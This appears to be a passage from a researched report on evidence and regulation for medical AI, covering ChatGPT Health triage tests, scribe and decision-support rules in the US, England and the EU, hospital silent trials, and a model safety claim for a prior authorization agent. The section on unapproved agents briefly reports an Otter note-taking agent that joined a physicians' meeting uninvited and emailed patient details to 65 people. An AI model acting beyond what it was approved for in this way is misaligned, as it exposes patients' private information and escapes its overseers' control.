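ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overestimated it in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. It was supposed to show a crisis-line banner when users were at risk of suicide, but Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that the banner appeared in only four of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. Mount Sinai adds that it appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they planned to hurt themselves.

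OpenAI objected that the study didn't reflect normal use. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it. That limited access contradicts Mount Sinai's press release, which mistakenly gives ChatGPT Health 40 million daily users. OpenAI's figure was for health questions in ChatGPT as a whole.

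In a partial retest, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that the 52% comes from four scenarios, the only ones whose sole acceptable answer was to go to the emergency department immediately. Two were about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Of the 64 answers to these scenarios, 33 were not urgent enough, and 28 of those were about asthma. A physician who checked part of the retest didn't agree that the asthma case required an immediate trip to the emergency department.

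The original test told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for the emergency department, and not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of each scenario to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and varied the format. These are the results for the four emergencies:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers scored as not urgent enough |
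|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| A patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| A patient's own style | One of four letters | 21% |

All the free-text answers scored as not urgent enough were classed as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For the harder ketoacidosis case, they typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Two AI judges had to turn that plan into a single letter and usually chose the less urgent one. Across all 60 scenarios, 60% of free-text answers similarly depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

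The format doesn't always shift scores in the same direction. In an earlier experiment on a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. So a single triage score isn't very informative unless the tester has tried other formats.

The retest weakens the 52% as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but it doesn't show that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region. Their main comparison also left out the versions in which someone plays down the symptoms. When they ran all 16 versions of two emergency cases on two models, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only seven of the 16 asthma versions and nine of the 16 ketoacidosis versions.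 The retest also didn't examine the crisis banner, a product feature that doesn't involve lettered answers.

A plan with conditions also depends on the patient carrying it out. Someone with ketoacidosis may be confused, have no ketone strips or stop reading after "get seen today". Bean and colleagues' trial raises this concern because participants often failed to use a chatbot's correct suggestions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a test in which the chatbot can ask questions and receive prewritten answers. This would address OpenAI's objection, but testing whether people follow the plan would still require real users.

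### Other tests of consumer chatbots

Smaller tests cover more products but in less depth. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) describes putting 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects to the US government's chatbot, which gave both right and wrong answers. Neither result can be converted into a rate of harm, because a seriously wrong answer may be one that nobody would act on.

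Such tests also go out of date quickly, since companies can change a chatbot without telling its users. Repeating the same questions every few months would at least show whether a product was getting better or worse. Illingworth's test was small but useful for this reason. It suggested that one known error had gone, and it drew attention to omissions, which patients are least able to spot.

### Whether patients learn anything

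A good answer educates a patient only if the patient understands it, and researchers have rarely measured understanding. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Current applications and challenges in large language models for patient care*, reviewed 89 studies from 2022 and 2023. Eighty-four tested LLMs as medical chatbots, and only five looked at using them to produce education materials. Researchers reported incorrect answers in 78 studies and incomplete answers also in 78. Only one of the 89 was a randomized quantitative study. The review is too old to describe today's models, but like the *JAMA* review, it suggests that early research mostly graded the text itself.

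Bean and colleagues' trial is much larger and more recent, but it didn't test whether people learned anything they could use later. The surveys and logs don't show this either. Yun and Bickmore asked people whether they followed a chatbot's advice, which doesn't show whether the advice was good or whether they understood it.

A trial that measures patients' understanding wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose 60% of patients leaving hospital can correctly explain how to take their medicines after the usual leaflet and talk with a nurse, and a chatbot raises this to 70%. By the formula used earlier for scribes, detecting that improvement would take about 353 patients per group. Detecting a fall in readmissions from 15% to 12% would take about 2,030 per group.

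In the smaller trial, researchers should ask patients to explain their treatment in their own words, and count dangerous misunderstandings, such as a wrong dose, separately from gaps in knowledge. They should ask again a few weeks later, when patients are managing their medicines at home and may have gone back to the chatbot with new questions.

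## What evidence regulators and health systems require for each function

In the US, the evidence a company must provide for a tool depends largely on the tool's intended use, meaning the purpose and users the company declares for it. A company can offer a general chatbot without first running a trial of whether people understand its answers about medicines. If the company sold the same software as a tool for calculating insulin doses, the software would be a medical device.

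MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the British regulator of medicines and devices, applies this rule to two ambient scribes that do the same thing. The one sold as a way to summarize visits isn't a medical device, but the one whose maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" is. A maker that promotes suggested diagnoses can't avoid medical device rules by adding a warning that the product isn't for diagnosis.

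A rule based on a tool's intended purpose is a poor guide to what can go wrong. An AI scribe that invents a diagnosis in a patient's note doesn't become a medical device under the British guidance, because an unintended output doesn't change the intended purpose. The MHRA still expects makers to design their products to limit such errors.

### Software that US device law excludes

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. An FDA presentation lists them, from administrative software to some decision support for clinicians. The administrative exclusion covers scheduling, billing, claims and checks on whether a patient qualifies for benefits. This exclusion doesn't depend on accuracy, so a billing tool that gets a third of its codes wrong is still exempt. The government can bring decision support back under device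 rules if it finds the software would probably have serious health consequences, but the act gives it no such power over administrative software.

Decision support has to earn its exemption. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency last revised on January 29, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings and continuous glucose readings.
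- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Tools for urgent decisions fail the last condition because the FDA assumes that clinicians won't have time to check them and that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and test results can escape enforcement, but it is a device if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours.

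Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the 2026 guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version, which critics said was holding back useful software. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A program that names one disease based on a patient's symptoms and lab values can therefore reach American doctors without FDA review, provided the alternatives are highly improbable and the program meets the other conditions.

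Naming a disease from written facts is close to what researchers test LLMs on most, so regulators' demands probably don't explain that focus. But it is unclear how many LLMs could meet the fourth condition. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language the data and studies behind their software, which is hard for a company that builds on another firm's model.

### Patients' tools and wellness products

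The FDA's exemption for decision support software covers only tools for health professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although under other policies the FDA chooses not to regulate many low-risk products. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots didn't currently fall under the FDA's oversight. So a patient who asks a general chatbot whether to skip her blood pressure tablets may get advice that the FDA would regulate if the maker had declared giving such advice as the product's purpose.

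FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, such as sleep and fitness trackers. A watch that estimates blood pressure can qualify if it doesn't pierce the skin and is only for wellness. Any numbers it displays that resemble those a clinic would use must be validated. The FDA doesn't intend to check whether these products meet its requirements for review before sale or for injury reporting. It also warns that being covered by the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

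A wellness product may tell users that seeing a professional could help, but it can't name a disease, call a reading abnormal or keep sending alerts to manage a condition. These limits discourage makers from selling an untested monitor as a lifestyle gadget. They could also mean that someone with a dangerous reading gets only a vague suggestion to see a doctor.

### The FDA's plans for generative AI

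By September 2026, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none that used generative AI. The agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on August 18 and took comments until October 19 (FDA, 2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper's main idea, a grid that rates software by how independently it acts and how harmful it would be to rely on a wrong output. Xu and colleagues rated agent skills in a similar way and found that the two ratings don't rise together, which is a good reason to use both.

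Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes a proposed "competency assessment" modeled on how doctors train, in which a device would first take benchmark tests and then have its performance confirmed in clinical use. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that tools for patients might need stronger controls because patients are less able to spot errors. The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

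None of this is policy yet, and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. The paper doesn't settle which generative tools count as devices, so it changes little for scribes or billing agents. If the FDA relies on benchmarks, the assessment will be easiest to run for diagnosis, which already has many benchmarks.

### Scribes in England and AI rules in the EU

England has relaxed its position on scribes. Version 2 of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* said that a scribe using generative AI to summarize a visit would probably be a medical device, and suppliers on the national registry needed at least class I registration, the lowest level. Under the MHRA's guidance of July 29, 2026, a scribe that only transcribes, summarizes, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review is not a medical device. Scribes that suggest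 diagnoses and agents that order tests by themselves are medical devices.

In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the ruling's clarity. The Royal College of Physicians objected that scribes interpret and prioritize what people said as well as transcribing it. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a related complaint that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. The errors that Fox and colleagues found, such as a note that omitted the diagnosis, support the college's objection.

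Class I registration was never strong evidence of accuracy, because British rules require outside certification only for class IIa and above. Its loss may matter more after a hospital has bought the scribe, because the registry had tied suppliers' duty to monitor their products to registration.

English hospitals have duties even when a scribe isn't a medical device. In its guidance, NHS England tells them to prepare a safety case and a hazard log, and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. These steps also apply to pilots, which can last at most four months. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent with the new ruling, adds that boards should make sure staff review every output, incident reporting is clear and contracts let the hospital deal with model updates. US device law has no equivalent duties for the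 software it excludes.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, in force for new devices since May 2021, also bases its requirements on the maker's stated purpose. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it. The EU's AI Act classes AI devices that need this outside assessment as high-risk and adds duties on risk management, human oversight and monitoring. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, and in December it proposed exempting medical devices from most of them.

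The AI Act is stricter than US device law on one kind of administrative AI. It lists as high-risk any AI that public authorities, or companies working for them, use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. That would probably include a European version of Medicare's WISeR pilot, but not a hospital's agent that only submits requests.

### Whether the most used functions face the lightest demands

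The table below shows how US device law applies to each kind of tool and what percentage of hospitals use it. The percentages come from Richwine and colleagues' 2025 survey.

| Function | Hospitals using AI for it | Likely US legal status | Evidence the FDA requires before use | Duty to monitor under device law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation: ambient scribes | 73% | Not a device if it only records and summarizes | None | None |
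| Monitoring: predicting inpatients' risks | 70% | Device if it raises urgent alerts | Usually authorization | Report deaths and serious injuries |
| Diagnosis: reading images | 55% | Device | Usually authorization | Report deaths and serious injuries |
| Diagnosis and treatment: decision support from written facts | 54% | Exempt if it meets all four conditions | None, but clinicians must be able to check the basis | None |
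| Administration: billing | 53% | Excluded by law | None | None |
| Patient education: chatbots for patients | 32% | Depends on the declared purpose | None for general information; often authorization for treatment advice | Depends on status |
| Home monitoring: wellness trackers | No comparable figure | Not a device, or one the FDA leaves alone | None, except validation of clinical-looking numbers | None enforced |

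AI tools for paperwork, such as scribes and billing tools, face light demands however many hospitals use them. Monitoring and imaging tools face stricter demands, so the most used functions don't always face the lightest ones. The 70% for monitoring includes some predictions that aren't urgent, so not all of it faces strict rules. The FDA's guidance isn't binding, and a hospital can't infer from it that the agency has authorized the sepsis alert the hospital already uses.

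The evidence requirements for AI regulated as a medical device are less strict than they look. Makers get most AI devices onto the US market by showing that they are about as safe and effective as a product already on sale, which rarely takes a randomized trial. AI scribes have been through several randomized trials, although device law didn't require them.

Device law may also increase the use of functions it doesn't regulate. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, says most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that companies are focusing on administrative tools until the FDA clarifies its requirements. If she is right, hospitals have so many administrative tools partly because device law doesn't require evidence for them.

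### What hospitals check themselves

Where the law requires no evidence, hospitals are the remaining safeguard. Most US hospitals with predictive AI say they test at least some models on their own patients' data. One of the better ways to do this is a silent trial, which tests a model before doctors start using it. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC, the measure used earlier for sepsis alerts, was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two new sets of patients.

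It is hard to say how common silent trials are, because nobody has reported what share of deployed tools went through one. The 75 studies in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* come to about seven a year, and they would cover less than 5% of FDA-authorized devices even if each had tested a different one. The true number of silent trials is probably much higher, since hospitals have little reason to publish a routine check. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the trials vary hugely in how teams run them and what they measure, so a vendor's statement that its tool passed one means little without the details.

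The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends, but does not require, that hospitals validate AI tools locally, continue to monitor them, and confidentially report safety events that involve AI.

Incident reporting requirements are weakest for AI tools that do paperwork. A hospital must tell the FDA if a medical device may have contributed to a death, but device law requires no report if an AI scribe that isn't a device puts the wrong dose in a note and the patient dies. The hospital may record a medication error without mentioning the scribe, and other hospitals using the same product would not learn about it.

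Responsibility for monitoring is also unclear. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience this doesn't always happen.

### Agents that nobody approved

Hospitals can't test AI tools they don't know they have. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in October that, in a survey of 250 health industry leaders responsible for security or AI strategy, 72% said AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal IT approval. Imprivata, a digital security company that benefits if hospitals worry about unapproved agents, paid for the survey.

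The 72% is the share of leaders who answered "yes", and one unapproved chatbot would be enough for that answer, so it doesn't mean that most agents lack approval. The survey also found agents in routine use at 28% of organizations, far above the 3% that McHugh and Higley gave for health systems. The two sources may have defined agents differently or covered different kinds of organizations. Neither figure reliably shows how common agents are, but unapproved tools are a real problem even if the survey exaggerates it.

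An AI tool can easily enter a hospital in a way that a review of purchases might miss. In Ontario in 2024, an Otter note-taking agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

Hospitals therefore need an inventory of functions as well as products before they can decide what to test. A scribe may start by summarizing visits and later gain a feature that suggests diagnoses, which would change its legal status and the tests it needs. For each function, the hospital should record who uses it, which model version it runs on, what it can read or change, and who is responsible for it. Bettelheim quotes an Imprivata executive who recommends giving agents access only for a specified task and time. This would limit the damage from an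 agent that is missing from the inventory, though it wouldn't show whether an approved one is accurate.

### A safety claim for a prior authorization agent

Suppose a hospital's inventory includes an agent that prepares requests to insurers for scans. US device law requires no evidence for it, so the hospital writes its own safety claim that the agent's errors will delay no more than one scan in 200 past the date the doctor set. The claim applies when trained staff use the agent for outpatient MRI and CT requests to two named insurers and check each request before sending it.

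| Part of the claim | Test | What would withdraw the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Function: preparing MRI and CT requests | In a silent trial, the agent stops before submitting, and reviewers compare its form with the chart | The hospital also uses it for appeals or other orders |
| Users: trained staff who check every request | Testers plant errors in drafts and count how many the staff catch | Staff stop checking, or catch too few errors |
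| Setting: two insurers' websites and one model version | Staff use it under supervision on both websites | A website, an insurer's policy or the model changes |
| Tolerated harm: one late scan in 200 | Reviewers follow every order from the doctor's signature to the scan | The agent causes ten or more late scans in 1,000 requests |

The first two tests together give the share of drafts with harmful errors that get past staff. If the agent makes a harmful error in a share e of its drafts, and staff catch a share r of those errors, the share that gets through is e(1 − r). If the silent trial finds harmful errors in 2% of drafts, staff have to catch at least 75% of them to meet the limit of 0.5%. If they catch only 70%, the rate is 0.6% and the claim fails, even though the agent hasn't changed.

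Supervised use then tests the whole process. By the method used earlier for the hospital assistant, 598 requests with no late scan caused by the agent would support the claim with 95% confidence. If the agent caused one late scan, the hospital would need about 950 requests in total. If only 5% of requests are urgent, the first 598 would include about 30 urgent ones. The hospital should therefore add past urgent cases to the silent trial and report them separately, because a wrong entry in the urgency field could do the most harm.

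The limit of ten late scans is a compromise. If the true rate stays at one in 200, the hospital has only about a 3% chance of reaching ten in 1,000 requests and withdrawing a good agent. But if the rate doubles, it has only a little over a 50% chance of noticing within those 1,000 requests. So when the hospital learns that the vendor has changed the model, it should suspend the agent and repeat the tests without waiting for the count.

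A benchmark score could help the hospital choose which agent to try first, and a BenchmarkCard could show which of these conditions the benchmark left out. The hospital would still need to run the tests with its own staff and insurers.

### The case against more rules

Testing delays tools that might help patients. In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access, discourage investment and hand leadership in medical AI to other countries. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, who would bear much of the cost, but delays would affect patients too.

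Keeping the current paperwork process also does harm. Suppose a hospital handles 20,000 authorization requests a year, and staff mistakes delay 1% of the scans. An agent that met the safety claim above would cut this to 0.5%, so an extra year of testing would mean 100 more late scans. But if the staff's rate were already 0.2%, the same agent could cause 60 more late scans a year, and the extra testing would protect patients. Few hospitals know their staff's error rate, so there is usually no measurement to support the argument that extra testing does more harm than good.

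The work would also be harder for small providers. A large health system can manage to follow 598 requests through to the scan, but doing so could take a rural clinic years. Bettelheim notes that rural hospitals may need AI the most and are also especially vulnerable. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use. Those centers have the staff to test what they build, so the proposal would do little for a small hospital that buys everything from vendors.

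Rules could require evidence without making every hospital gather all of it alone. In the FDA's TEMPO pilot, companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorization. England's registry of AI scribes keeps each supplier's evidence in one place, although suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. For a prior authorization agent, several small hospitals could pool their requests to measure its error rate, as long as they use the same model and insurers. Each hospital would still have to test how many errors its own staff catch, which it could do by planting a few dozen errors, without any new law.
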